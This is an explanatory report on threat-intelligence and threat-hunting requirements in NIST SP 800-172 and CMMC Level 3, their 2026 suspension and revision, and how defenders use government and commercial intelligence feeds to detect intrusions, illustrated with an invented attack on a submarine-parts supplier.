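# Threat-intelligence and threat-hunting requirements that depend on government information sharing

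## The rules, the adversary and the terms

Threat intelligence is information about attackers that has been analyzed to guide defenders' decisions. Threat hunting is a search for intruders that existing defenses have missed. Both appear in Special Publication 800-172 (SP 800-172), a set of security requirements that United States federal agencies can impose on companies holding sensitive government information. Its publisher is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal government's information security standards.

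A company can hire analysts and buy monitoring tools to meet these requirements. It is harder to learn what a foreign state's hackers are currently doing, because governments learn much of this first. In practice, the requirements therefore depend on programs through which agencies share what they know. For defense contractors, the main one is the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, a voluntary exchange of threat information with the Department of Defense. Developers of advanced AI models face the same problem, since a state that steals weapons designs has reason to want the models too.

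The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, and many of its recent documents use that name. Its name in statute has not changed, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes, though a defense bill pending in July 2026 would make the two names equivalent.

### What the rules protect

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies and contractors to protect. Export-controlled technical data is a typical example. A 2010 executive order created the CUI program to fix inconsistent markings, weak safeguards and needless restrictions. The National Archives keeps a public registry of the categories.

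The fix has been partial. Contractors told the Department of Defense in 2026 that it still marked CUI inconsistently (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Because the security requirements depend on the label, a company that does not know which files are CUI cannot determine which of its systems the rules cover.

SP 800-171, an older NIST publication, sets the baseline. Its Revision 2, which the Department of Defense still enforces, contains 110 requirements, many of them covering basic practices such as controlling who may log in, specifying what the logs record and dealing with known flaws. SP 800-172 adds a second layer for CUI tied to what NIST terms a critical program or a high value asset. Its 2021 edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), explains that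 the baseline was never meant for skilled and patient adversaries. CUI needs the extra protection when such an adversary is likely to want it, not merely because of its category.

The added requirements also assume that such an adversary may get past the outer defenses whatever the company does. They therefore cover systems that are hard to penetrate, ways to limit the damage once someone is inside, and ways to keep working under attack. Intelligence and hunting are needed because a defender who has to assume that an intruder may already be on the network needs some idea of what to look for.

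NIST cannot impose the requirements in SP 800-172 on a company. They bind only when a federal agency writes them into a contract, grant or other agreement. The agency decides which of its programs are critical, chooses the requirements it wants (NIST does not expect any agency to choose them all) and fills in the blanks in some of them, such as how often a company must do something. Two companies that hold similar drawings can therefore face different requirements. The requirements apply only to machines that handle CUI or protect those that do, and a company may put these machines in a separate part of its network to keep the rest out of scope.

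A standard clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to safeguard covered defense information, follow the baseline in SP 800-171, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. No comparable clause applies SP 800-172 to every contract. A proposed government-wide rule, updated in June 2026, would extend duties derived from SP 800-171 to CUI under all federal contracts, including civilian ones.

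### Editions, and where certification stands

NIST published the first edition of SP 800-172 on February 2, 2021. On May 13, 2026, it replaced that edition with the final Revision 3, by Pillitteri and Ross (2026), under the same title. NIST skipped Revisions 1 and 2 so that the number would match that of SP 800-171. Some lawyers still call the 2021 edition "Revision 2", as the law firm Wiley does in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026). Wiley counts 80 new requirements in Revision 3, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed. Much of the new material concerns supply chains, and some of it concerns threat detection.

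The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the one scheme that was going to make SP 800-172 routine, does not yet use the revised edition. The Department of Defense uses CMMC to check that contractors do what their contracts require. Level 1 covers companies that hold ordinary contract information but no CUI. Level 2 covers companies with CUI and is based on the 110 baseline requirements. Level 3 is for the department's most critical programs. A company seeking Level 3 must first pass an outside assessment at Level 2, then implement 24 requirements from the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172 and have a government assessment center confirm that it has done so. The department has said that it will need further rulemaking to update Level 3.

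Whether anyone has to reach Level 3 is now a separate question. The department planned to phase in CMMC over three years, but in July 2026 it stopped after the first phase. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (Wiley, 2026) sets out the planned schedule.

| Phase | Planned start | What it was to bring | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
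| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2; Level 3 at the department's discretion | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Level 3 in all applicable contracts | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | Full implementation | Suspended |

The suspension began on July 13, 2026. While it lasts, the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* bar program managers from designating Level 3. Program managers must remove Level 3 from open solicitations, and contracting officers must remove it from existing contracts at the next option period or scheduled modification. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) warns clients that the old terms still bind the contractor until then. MeriTalk reported that the department went further on September 3, issuing a binding acquisition instruction to remove third-party assessments.

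The main stated reason was cost, especially to small firms. MeriTalk cites a Small Business Administration estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small company that needs an outside assessor. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that more than half of the respondents to its request for comment favored the pause and some degree of reform. But according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's digest of press reports, internal summaries of 997 replies cited software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what needs protecting, as well as assessors' fees. These replies somewhat complicate the stated reason, because contractors would have to pay for much of this to secure the information even without a certificate.

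In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a departmental task force had outlined short- and medium-term options, including better marking of CUI, a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 and a narrower restart of Phase 2. By October 30 the department had approved none of them and had set no new date. As far as public reporting shows, the Level 3 rule still exists at the start of December 2026, but it is based on a superseded text and program managers may not use it.

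The suspension weakens the common claim that Level 3 "makes SP 800-172 binding" on the most sensitive contractors. Level 3 was due to do that, but the suspension came before it had become routine. SP 800-172 itself is unchanged. The department's procedures still let program managers require additional protections where law and regulation allow, and civilian agencies never depended on CMMC, so an agency that wants a contractor to hunt for intruders can put that in the contract. The 72-hour reporting duty, which is one of the ways the government learns about intrusions, also remains in force.

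### The adversary and a new kind of target

Ross and colleagues use "advanced persistent threat" (APT) to mean an adversary with the expertise and resources to create its own openings through hacking, physical access or deception. It uses these openings to steal information, disrupt an organization's work or get into position to do either later. It pursues its target repeatedly over a long period and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. The term usually refers to states or groups working for them, and their skill varies widely.

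Defense drawings are the classic target for theft, and AI model weights are a newer one. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a trained AI model responds to input. Producing them takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware. A state might steal weights to avoid that expense and delay, or to obtain an unreleased model. It could also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, or study it for weaknesses in systems that a rival relies on. Weights that a company trains for its own business are not ordinarily CUI, so SP 800-172 does not require the developer to protect them. A developer may adopt the requirements voluntarily, but they were written to protect CUI.

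### One intrusion at three levels of detail

People in the field use "threat intelligence" for very different things, and an example helps to separate them. Suppose an engineer at a small firm that makes parts for submarine pumps gets a message from a fake recruiter. The attached job description installs a small program, which contacts a web domain that is nine days old. Over the next month, the intruder steals an administrator's password and reaches the file server with the same remote-access tool that the firm's IT staff use. The intruder then packs drawings into archives and sends them at night to an account at an ordinary cloud storage company.

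The simplest record of the case is a handful of indicators of compromise, which are traces that a defender can search for. Here they would be the domain name, the IP address of the server behind it and the hash of the job description file, a short string computed from the file's contents and used to identify it. Another firm that receives these can check its logs in minutes, and a match is good reason to investigate. But the intruder can easily replace them. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, and a new domain costs a few dollars. If the same people attack another firm next month, that firm may search for all three traces and find nothing.

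An attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) last longer, because changing them means retraining people and rebuilding a method that works. TTPs are the ways an attacker works, such as posing as a recruiter, using a stolen administrator account, running tools already on the network, or uploading data to a reputable cloud service at night. They are also harder to search for, because real administrators use remote-access tools too and sometimes work at night. Defenders have to know what is normal on their own network before a TTP is much use to them.

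Finished intelligence is an analyst's judgment about what the facts mean, with some statement of how confident the analyst is. In this case, an analyst might write that the intruders work for a particular foreign navy's intelligence service and want data on pump noise. The analyst might add that they have entered four small suppliers since the spring because each has a network connection to the same shipyard, and that they tend to come back within weeks of being removed. Nobody can load this into a detection tool, but the firm's managers can use it to decide which drawings to take offline, and its hunters would know to start with the shipyard connection.

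Under the definition at the start, a list of addresses becomes threat intelligence only when someone adds who used them, when, and for what purpose. This is true even if a vendor already labels the bare list threat intelligence.

### What a government may know that a company cannot

The pump-parts firm can see only its own network, and not all of that clearly. A government may have several other sources of information on the same operation. An agency might learn of the new domain or the list of targets from signals intelligence (intercepted communications and access to foreign networks) before the recruiter's message goes out. A human source inside the foreign service might know why it wants pump drawings, which no log file would show. Investigators with a court order can seize a rented server and find files stolen from companies that never noticed the theft. An agency that collects reports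 from many victims can spot that four unrelated suppliers share one customer.

A public example came on the day of the CMMC suspension, when the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 15 international partner agencies warned that Russian actors were targeting badly configured routers in the defense, energy, communications and healthcare sectors, as Byte Back noted. A single victim would have seen only the problem with its own router.

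Governments miss intrusions too. Large cloud providers and security companies also watch very many networks, so a government's view across victims gives it a much greater advantage over a small supplier than over these companies. But a private company cannot lawfully build national-scale interception, a network of agents in foreign services or powers of seizure. Intelligence from these sources is also the hardest to share. If an agency learns of a domain by interception and thousands of firms suddenly block it, the intruders can work out that someone was listening.

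## The requirements and the outside intelligence each one calls for

Six requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 depend on knowing something about the attacker, though to very different degrees. Requirements whose numbers begin with 3.6 cover incident response, those with 3.11 cover risk assessment, and those with 3.14 cover system and information integrity. The final "e" marks an enhanced requirement. SP 800-172 classes all six as damage-limiting operations, so their main purpose is to find and contain an intruder who is already inside.

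Each of the six requirements has at least one organization-defined parameter, a blank that an agency or company fills in. CMMC Level 3 includes all six. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 3* (2024) therefore shows how an agency turns the general text into something it can check, and it is useful for this even while Level 3 is suspended.

Under the guide, government assessors read documents, interview staff and test the company's tools and procedures. They check a list of objectives for each requirement, and the company must meet every objective that applies. The objectives come from NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2022), which NIST withdrew when it issued Revision 3 and replaced with new procedures by Pillitteri and Ross (2026). The CMMC rule, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal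 regulations), adopts outside standards by formal reference, so the withdrawal does not by itself change what a Level 3 assessor would check.

### Bringing intelligence in

Requirement 3.11.1e calls for a risk assessment that uses outside threat intelligence, and it has a blank for the sources of that intelligence. The assessment must guide how the company designs its systems, which security products it chooses, what it monitors, where it hunts for threats, and how it responds to and recovers from incidents. The company can then trace these decisions to something it knows about attackers. If the pump-parts firm learned that intruders were reaching a shipyard through small suppliers, for example, it might move its drawings off any server connected to the shipyard.

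For Level 3, the Department of Defense filled in the blank with "open or commercial sources, and any DoD-provided sources". Open or commercial sources are the minimum. The guide adds that one source is not enough. The company in its example receives three feeds: one from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of such teams; one from US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team that is now part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; and one from the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3).

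To satisfy an assessor, the company needs to do more than subscribe to feeds. It needs a method for assessing risk, and the assessor checks separately that intelligence informs system design, the choice of products, monitoring, hunting, and response and recovery. The guide also suggests asking how the company takes in and analyzes its feeds, and whether the people who monitor and hunt can explain what they do with the results. Feeds can contain very large volumes of information, and the department leaves it to the company to find what matters.

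Requirement 3.14.6e is more technical. It requires a company to obtain threat indicators and "effective mitigations", meaning countermeasures that have worked for others, and use them to guide intrusion detection and hunting. The requirement leaves a blank for the external organizations that supply them. This mostly produces new detection rules and leads for hunters. The pump-parts firm could load the fake recruiter's domain and the hash of the job description into its monitoring tools the same day. If another victim had found it useful, the firm could also set an alert for large uploads at night.

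Ross and colleagues come closest here to acknowledging the dependence on government. Their explanation lists several sharing groups, including the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program. They then add that government sources offer "qualified" organizations outside the federal government unclassified indicators based on classified information, in a form that detection systems can readily use. A company might therefore receive a domain name learned through interception without having access to the interception. Each program's rules determine which companies qualify.

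### The people who act on it

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor a company's systems and respond to incidents. Under 3.6.1e, a company must establish and maintain one. Its analysts work mostly with internal data, combining event records from firewalls, routers, servers and laptops to identify incidents. The requirement leaves a blank for the hours of operation, which Level 3 sets at 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Staff may work remotely or on call, and a company may hire an outside firm to do the work.

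The guide's example is a medium-sized company whose SOC runs 12 hours a day on weekdays. Instead of hiring a night shift, it puts expert consultants on call, improves its automated alerts and requires two team members to connect within 15 minutes of an alert. An assessor would want to know what triggers the call and whether enough trained people can answer it. The arrangement is a sensible way to limit costs, but it makes the company rely heavily on its alerts. The intruder in the pump example used the same remote-access tool as the IT staff and uploaded files to an ordinary cloud service. At 3 a.m. no one would get a call about that unless somebody had already written a rule for it, and outside intelligence is one thing that might have prompted them to write it.

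When the SOC finds an incident, the response team takes over. Requirement 3.6.2e calls for a team that the company can deploy within a set time. The requirement leaves only that time open, and Level 3 sets it at 24 hours. The team includes specialists in forensics and malicious code, who preserve evidence, contain the intrusion and help restore systems. They do not always have to travel, because the department counts a remote connection as deployment if it gives them the same control they would have at the keyboard. A physically isolated network at a distant site still needs someone there in person.

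The requirement for a response team calls for less outside intelligence than the others. Ross and colleagues expect the team's size and skills to reflect known and anticipated threats, but a competent team can investigate a compromised server without a government feed. The team matters more as a source of intelligence for others. It should know how to preserve the chain of custody (the record of who has handled each piece of evidence) for law enforcement or counterintelligence, and the traces it recovers from one victim can become another company's indicators.

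### Hunting and thinking again

Threat hunting, under 3.11.2e, is based on the possibility that an intrusion will never trigger an alert. A company must search its systems for indicators of compromise and "detect, track, and disrupt" threats that have evaded its existing controls. It does this using intelligence and its own logs. A successful hunt exposes an intrusion and may also produce new information about the attacker. The 2021 edition allows but does not require the company to share this information with other companies, government agencies or an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which companies in one sector exchange threat information.

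The requirement leaves blanks for how often to hunt, which events should start a hunt, and which systems to search. For Level 3, the department chose hunting "on an on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant". It explains "aperiodic" as activity that recurs without an identifiable pattern. Software collects and analyzes logs continuously, and people hunt as needed or as planned. The requirement sets no minimum number of hunts. Read literally, the "or" would let a company wait for signs of trouble, though the guide's explanation implies that hunting goes on regardless. The company still has to define which systems are in scope.

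An assessor looks for a hunting method, named hunters with suitable qualifications, a documented list of trusted feeds, and approved reasons for excluding any system. Under the guide, the assessor also checks whether hunters combine several events to spot suspicious behavior, which is a better sign of skill than the other items.

The guide gives an invented example of a hunt in which a contractor receives indicators from a DC3 feed for an APT's attacks on defense companies. The attacks use a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before defenders know about it, and probably began within the past month. A hunter searches the logs and finds a match from three days earlier on a human resources system. The team isolates the machine, copies its storage and looks for other affected systems. It determines that the intruder took nothing and reports its findings to DC3. The hunt goes very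 smoothly, but the example shows what the department hopes the requirement will achieve.

Requirement 3.11.5e obliges a company to assess how well its security solutions deal with the risks it expects, using "current and accumulated threat intelligence". The requirement leaves the frequency blank. The assessment produces a list of things to change. Suppose the pump-parts firm had bought a filter that blocks email links to domains already known to be malicious. The firm might dismiss one report of an attack from a nine-day-old domain as bad luck. But after a year of reports that the same group registers a new domain for every target, it would have to conclude that the filter does little against this group, and might decide to block all very new domains.

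Other parts of Level 3 also draw on knowledge of attackers. For example, companies must align practical security training with current threat scenarios, and Ross and colleagues expect penetration testers to take account of the attack techniques a company anticipates. A fairly general picture of the threat is enough for these activities, but hunting for a particular state group often requires more specific information.

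### What Revision 3 changes

In the final public draft of Revision 3 (Ross et al., September 2025), NIST withdrew two of the six requirements, rewrote the other four and added several that bear on intelligence. NIST took comments on the draft until November 14, so the final wording may differ in places from the wording given here.

| 2021 edition | September 2025 draft of Revision 3 | Main difference |
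|---|---|---|
| 3.6.1e, security operations center | 03.06.01E | No blank for operating hours |
| 3.6.2e, incident response team | 03.06.02E, integrated incident response team | The team must be able to go to any location the company identifies; the time is still blank |
| 3.11.1e, threat-informed risk assessment | 03.11.01E, threat awareness program | The company needs a way to share intelligence across organizations |
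| 3.11.2e, threat hunting | 03.11.02E | The company must maintain a standing capability; only the frequency is blank |
| 3.11.5e, reassessment against accumulated intelligence | Withdrawn; NIST points to 03.11.01E, 03.11.03E (predictive analytics) and four baseline requirements in SP 800-171 | No single requirement combines the old elements |
| 3.14.6e, threat indicators | Withdrawn; NIST points to 03.11.02E and 03.11.09E (indicators of compromise) | The company must also distribute indicators to named staff or roles |
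| No direct equivalent | 03.06.03E, behavior analysis | The company must analyze anomalous or suspected hostile behavior |
| No direct equivalent | 03.11.08E, dynamic threat awareness | The company must keep track of the current threat by means it or the agency specifies |
| No direct equivalent | 03.11.12E, automated sharing | The company must use automated mechanisms to share intelligence |

The change to 3.11.1e is the most important for companies that depend on others for intelligence. The 2021 version required a company to use intelligence from certain sources, which it could do by buying reports and reading them carefully. Under 03.11.01E, it must run a threat awareness program that includes a "cross-organization information-sharing capability", so it needs some continuing relationship with others who know about threats. The draft allows for one-to-one arrangements, including between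 government and companies, and for groups with many members. Some information may be shared freely, and some may require special agreements.

Revision 3 requires a cross-organization sharing capability, which the Department of Defense guide already treats as possible evidence for 3.11.1e. Under that guide, an assessor may examine documents about the capability and interview people with whom the company shares information.

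How much a company must share is less clear. Automated sharing under 03.11.12E could mean sending out indicators within minutes of finding them. But the draft's explanation is mainly about getting detection signatures into monitoring tools quickly, which a company can do without sharing anything itself. A company that only buys a commercial feed would have a weak case that it has a sharing capability, and an ISAC member that mostly receives information would have a better one. Neither 03.11.01E nor 03.11.12E has a blank where an agency could specify how much sharing it requires, so the agency would have to do that elsewhere in the contract.

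NIST may have changed the wording more to match SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies and others, than because it decided that companies should share more. Bringing the requirements closer to that catalogue was one of its stated aims, and the draft lists a control in the catalogue as the source of 03.11.01E and an extension of the same control as the source of 03.11.12E. Sharing across organizations is easier for a federal agency, which has many sister agencies, than for a machine shop with 40 employees, which may have to look harder for a partner and may have little to offer one.

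03.11.01E also omits the 2021 requirement's list of decisions that intelligence had to inform, from system design to recovery. A company could set up an excellent exchange and make poor use of it without obviously breaching this requirement. Other requirements partly make up for the omission. Ross and colleagues explain that what a company learns under 03.11.08E should inform its security operations, so that it might, for example, demand stronger proof of identity when the threat level rises. But NIST has withdrawn 3.11.5e, the plainest instruction to judge existing defenses against what the company has learned over time, and spread that work over six other requirements.

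Most of what 3.14.6e required survives in 03.11.09E, which requires a company to discover, collect and distribute indicators. It has one blank for the sources and another for the staff who receive the indicators. The explanation again names the Defense Industrial Base program, along with FIRST, US-CERT and the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established response center. Neither successor's draft explanation includes the remark about unclassified indicators based on classified information. The government may still provide them, but a company reading the new text would be less likely to learn that they exist.

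The SOC requirement becomes shorter and appears weaker. It has no blank for operating hours, so an agency that wants round-the-clock cover has to write that into the contract separately. The draft adds tool developers to the response team and describes the team as a place where staff share what they know about an adversary.

The behavior analysis in 03.06.03E, by contrast, lets a company produce its own intelligence. The draft suggests studying what intruders do in a deception environment, a set of decoy systems not used for real work. The files an intruder looks for and the timing of the visit can reveal methods and interests. This could be especially useful to a company that an attacker has singled out, since no feed will contain a technique that the attacker has used nowhere else.

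### Whether a company can pass without the government

For the most part, a company does not need government programs to comply, although this material names them throughout. Both editions name them in the explanations, as examples of where indicators "may be available", and the requirements themselves leave the sources blank. CMMC Level 3 is the exception, because its version of 3.11.1e mentions sources provided by the Department of Defense.

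Even there, the natural reading of "any" is that a company must use whatever the department gives it, if anything. The CMMC regulation has the same wording, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reposts federal rules. The instruction to have more than one source comes from the guide, which opens with a notice that its contents do not have the force of law. Two decent commercial feeds would appear to satisfy both the regulation and the guide. An assessor might disapprove of a company that could have joined the Defense Industrial Base program and never applied, but none of the objectives for 3.11.1e requires it to join. Oddly, a company that does join takes on an extra duty, because it then has department sources that it must use.

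The other requirements are even easier to meet without government help. A SOC's hours and a response team's deadline don't depend on a threat feed. A company can hunt with purchased indicators and reassess its defenses against commercial reports. Under the Revision 3 draft, it could share intelligence through an industry group. An agency could require a government source by naming a government program in the blank for sources in 03.11.09E, but it would have to make sure the contractor was eligible to join.

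The department's own hunting example shows how a contractor can depend on the DC3 feed in practice. Without the feed, the contractor would still have its hunters, its method and its logs, and the trace from three days earlier would still be there. But the attack uses an unknown flaw, and the guide says that automated alerts generally do not go off in such cases. The hunters would have no particular reason to look at the human resources system that week. They might get the same indicators from a commercial provider, if another of its customers had been attacked and had noticed. Otherwise they would have to notice the machine's unusual behavior themselves.

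They might manage it, because the guide describes hunting for departures from a company's normal activity, which requires good knowledge of the company's own network more than secrets about the attacker. Level 3 gives this approach less formal weight than it might, because the department left out 3.14.2e, a separate requirement to monitor continuously for anomalous or suspicious behavior. The omission probably matters less than it seems, since NIST withdrew the same requirement from the Revision 3 draft, saying the SP 800-171 baseline covers it. Anomaly hunting is harder against someone who behaves like an administrator, as the pump-parts intruder did.

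None of this would necessarily affect the company's certificate. With or without the government feed, the company could show the assessor the same hunting procedure, list of trusted sources and duty roster. Under the objectives, the assessor checks that a capability exists, that qualified people run it and that intelligence reaches them, but not how long the company takes to notice an intruder. Yet Ross and colleagues say one aim of hunting is to "measurably improve" the speed and accuracy of responses. Penetration testing comes closer to measuring this, because someone tries to break in. But its stated purpose is to find weaknesses, and the fuller exercises in which a red team imitates a real adversary are optional.

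Before a company can earn a Level 3 certificate, it must pass Level 2 with a perfect score and no open items, as National Law Review notes. A certified company should therefore at least have logs to search and people who know how to search them, and threat intelligence would be useless to it without them. But the certificate doesn't indicate how good those hunters are, because a Level 3 assessment doesn't grade how well a company hunts. ND-ISAC, the defense industry's sharing center, directs companies working on the Level 3 version of 3.14.6e to the Hunting Maturity Model, which does grade an organization's hunting and sets out how to improve it.

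Conversely, a company with two gifted analysts and an unusually well-understood network might catch a state intruder but still fail Level 3 because nobody is on call at weekends. Access to government intelligence does not guarantee detection either, since the intelligence may arrive after the drawings have been stolen.

The requirements do not automatically extend to subcontractors. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published two months before the suspension, explained that when a main contract called for Level 3, a subcontractor handling CUI would by default need only an independent assessment at Level 2, which includes none of the six requirements. If the shipyard in the pump example had to meet Level 3, it would need hunters and more than one source of intelligence. The four small suppliers the intruders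 were working through would need neither unless the government instructed otherwise.

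## How a security team turns intelligence into a detected intrusion

In the Department of Defense's hunting example, the attackers have already left traces on the contractor's human resources system by the time the DC3 feed arrives, but no alert has gone off. Whether the staff detect the intrusion depends on what they do with a short list of indicators.

### From a feed to a working search

The team first has to decide how far to trust the indicators on the list. That can depend on an indicator's source, its age, the sender's confidence in it and the threat behind it, according to *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Without that context, an analyst can't easily decide whether to log, watch or block an indicator.

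The guide does not describe the indicators in its example, so suppose they include a domain that the attackers' malware contacts and the IP address of the server behind it. If a large hosting company owns the server, hundreds of harmless websites may share the address, and blocking it would cut staff off from all of them, so the domain is safer to block. The analyst also checks who else may see the list. Many senders specify this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels ranging from TLP:CLEAR, for information anyone may share, to TLP:RED, for information that must stay within the original exchange.

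The team then has to put the indicators into a form that software can use. In the guide's example, the lead hunter copies them into a company template, emails them to the team and adds them to a dashboard. This works for a dozen indicators but not for ten thousand, so larger exchanges rely on two standards. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common format for threat information. A STIX record for the domain can hold the pattern to search for, the dates between which it is valid, the sender's confidence, and links to records about the malware and the group using it. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for delivering such records between organizations. With both, a company's tools can start looking for a new domain before anyone has read about it. But feeds vary in quality, and Paine advises companies to consider how far they trust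 each one before letting it change their defenses automatically.

Intelligence about attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures is harder to convert into detection rules because it usually arrives as prose. An analyst has to read how a group behaves and write a rule that recognizes that behavior in the company's own logs. Language models can now do some of this work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that extracts cloud indicators and attack techniques from the text and images of threat reports and drafts detection rules with 92% precision and 98% recall. Most of the drafts compile into queries that will run, but a query can run and still miss the attack. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues), a Microsoft benchmark, therefore uses emulated attacks on Linux and cloud systems to evaluate the rules that AI agents write.

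### Live rules and stored logs

The security team loads the finished indicators into its firewalls, its DNS servers, and the monitoring software on laptops and servers. These tools then block any contact with a listed domain or raise an alert. The Department of Defense wants companies to test this by checking that they can block sample indicators and find them both on individual machines and in stored data.

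A live rule can only catch activity that occurs after the company installs it. In the guide's example, the traces are three days old. If the malware contacts its server once a week, the rule might catch it four days later, but if the attackers have already moved to another domain, the rule will never catch it. The hunters therefore also search old records in the company's security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects and stores logs from many machines and sends alerts. This search produces the match because the infected machine had logged the activity and sent the record to the SIEM.

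A security team needs to have records of past activity on its systems before the indicators arrive. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), a report by the nonprofit research organization MITRE for US Cyber Command, points out that most evidence of malicious behavior is transient. A running process, for example, disappears when it ends, so a company that starts recording on the day the indicators arrive can't search the previous month.

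Where a company collects its logs also matters. Sensors at the edge of a network may record the break-in and the theft, but they record little of what the intruder does in between. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated logs of attacks reconstructed from published reports. With every log available, there was enough evidence to establish 97.3% of the attackers' actions, compared with 85.3% for logs from the computers alone and 37.3% for network logs alone. A small firm that can afford only one kind should probably start with logs from its computers.

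### Triage, response and the report back

A match does not prove an intrusion. The attackers may have hijacked a server that its owner still uses for legitimate purposes, and an employee may have had an innocent reason to connect to it. Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate further. For the human resources system, an analyst would want to know which program made the connection, under whose account, and what the machine did next.

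In the guide's example, the hunters alert the incident response team while still copying the quarantined machine's storage. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can automate some of the response. For example, it can make the firewall block a remote address as soon as an alert reaches the SIEM.

The example leaves out a risk of acting quickly. An intruder with access to five machines will notice losing one, and may switch tools on the other four before anyone finds them. Against a patient state group, a team might prefer to watch for a day or two and then cut off all access at once, although the group could steal more drawings in the meantime.

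Finally, the contractor tells DC3 what it found. DC3 runs a free portal where partners can submit malware, network traffic and the contents of a computer's memory. They can ask specialists to examine a submission, get an automated malware report within minutes, or phone an analyst at any hour. DC3 also produces indicators from companies' reports, so a second domain found on the human resources system could give another contractor its first lead.

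### Why hashes expire and habits last

In 2013, the security architect David Bianco ranked indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, and called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. The table applies its six levels, from the bottom up, to the pump-parts intrusion. Some details in the table are invented.

| Level | Example | What the intruder must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | The hash of the fake job description | Alter one character and save the file |
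| IP addresses | The server behind the nine-day-old domain | Rent another server |
| Domain names | The nine-day-old domain | Register another plausible name |
| Network and host artifacts | The malware's habit of contacting its server every 47 minutes | Reconfigure or rewrite the malware |
| Tools | The malware itself | Build or buy a replacement and learn to use it |
| TTPs | Posing as a recruiter, then working as an administrator | Plan and practice a different kind of operation |

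The ranking also reflects the defender's effort. Hashes and addresses are easy to collect and load into tools, while TTPs are harder to identify and apply, according to Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*. Paine adds that precision tends to fall toward the top. A hash identifies one exact file and almost never raises a false alarm, but a rule that flags large uploads at night will catch the backup system and an engineer working late as well as the intruder. MITRE's *Summiting the Pyramid* project tries to ease this trade-off by helping defenders write rules that are both accurate and hard to evade (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024).

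This order of difficulty is not strict. Some attack tools let users change traffic patterns through a settings file, so an artifact expected to be hard to change may take only minutes to alter. Some careless attackers also keep the same domain for a year.

Defenders usually give an indicator an expiry date and then remove it from their live rules, because a stale address may be reassigned to an innocent customer of the same hosting company. Expired indicators can still reveal past intrusions. In November, a company that kept its March logs can search them for a domain that attackers abandoned in March, even though blocking that domain is no longer useful.

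The lower levels help least against an intruder who uses tools already on the system, a practice known as living off the land. For example, an intruder can use PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to steal passwords, copy files and start programs on other machines. Its hash is the same on every computer with that version, so a company that blocked it would also stop its own administrators from using the tool. If the intruder logs in with a real employee's password and sends files to a well-known cloud service, there may be no malicious file, address or domain to share. The remaining evidence is behavior, such as an unusual command, an account logging in to a machine it has never used, or a word processor starting a program it has no reason to start. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, advises hunters to look for patterns of behavior in these cases instead of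 fixed indicators.

### Where a hunt begins

A hunt can start from an indicator, a hypothesis about an attacker's methods, or something odd in the company's own data. Most teams mix these approaches, which depend on outsiders to different degrees.

The guide's example is an indicator hunt, which a junior analyst can do quickly and which gives a fairly clear answer. It depends almost entirely on outsiders, because someone must have found the attack elsewhere, extracted the indicator and shared it while it could still match something. An attacker can defeat it by setting up a new server for every victim. Paine still makes a good case for indicators at small suppliers, which can use them without a large security team. A prime contractor can also pass indicators to a subcontractor, protecting both companies.

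A hypothesis hunt starts from a TTP. Daszczyszak and colleagues set out a method in which hunters state what the attacker would do, work out which records would show it, check that the company collects those records, and then write and tune a query. Suppose the pump-parts firm's hunters hypothesize that someone is using an administrator's account to pack drawings into archives and upload them at night. They need records of logins, of programs starting on the file server and of outgoing traffic. They find that the file server doesn't record when programs start, so they turn on that logging and wait. Two weeks later the query returns 40 hits. The nightly backup accounts for 38 of them, and the hunters follow up on the other two by phone.

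Hypothesis hunts need less outside information, and much of it is public. MITRE's ATT&CK is a free catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, compiled from open reports. Daszczyszak and colleagues argue that Windows and other systems limit what an intruder can do after breaking in, so attackers must use known techniques or devote vast resources to inventing new ones. That constrains most attackers, but the most capable states have the resources. A firm with two hunters also can't test for every technique in the catalogue. A government can help by telling them which few techniques a particular group is now using against naval suppliers.

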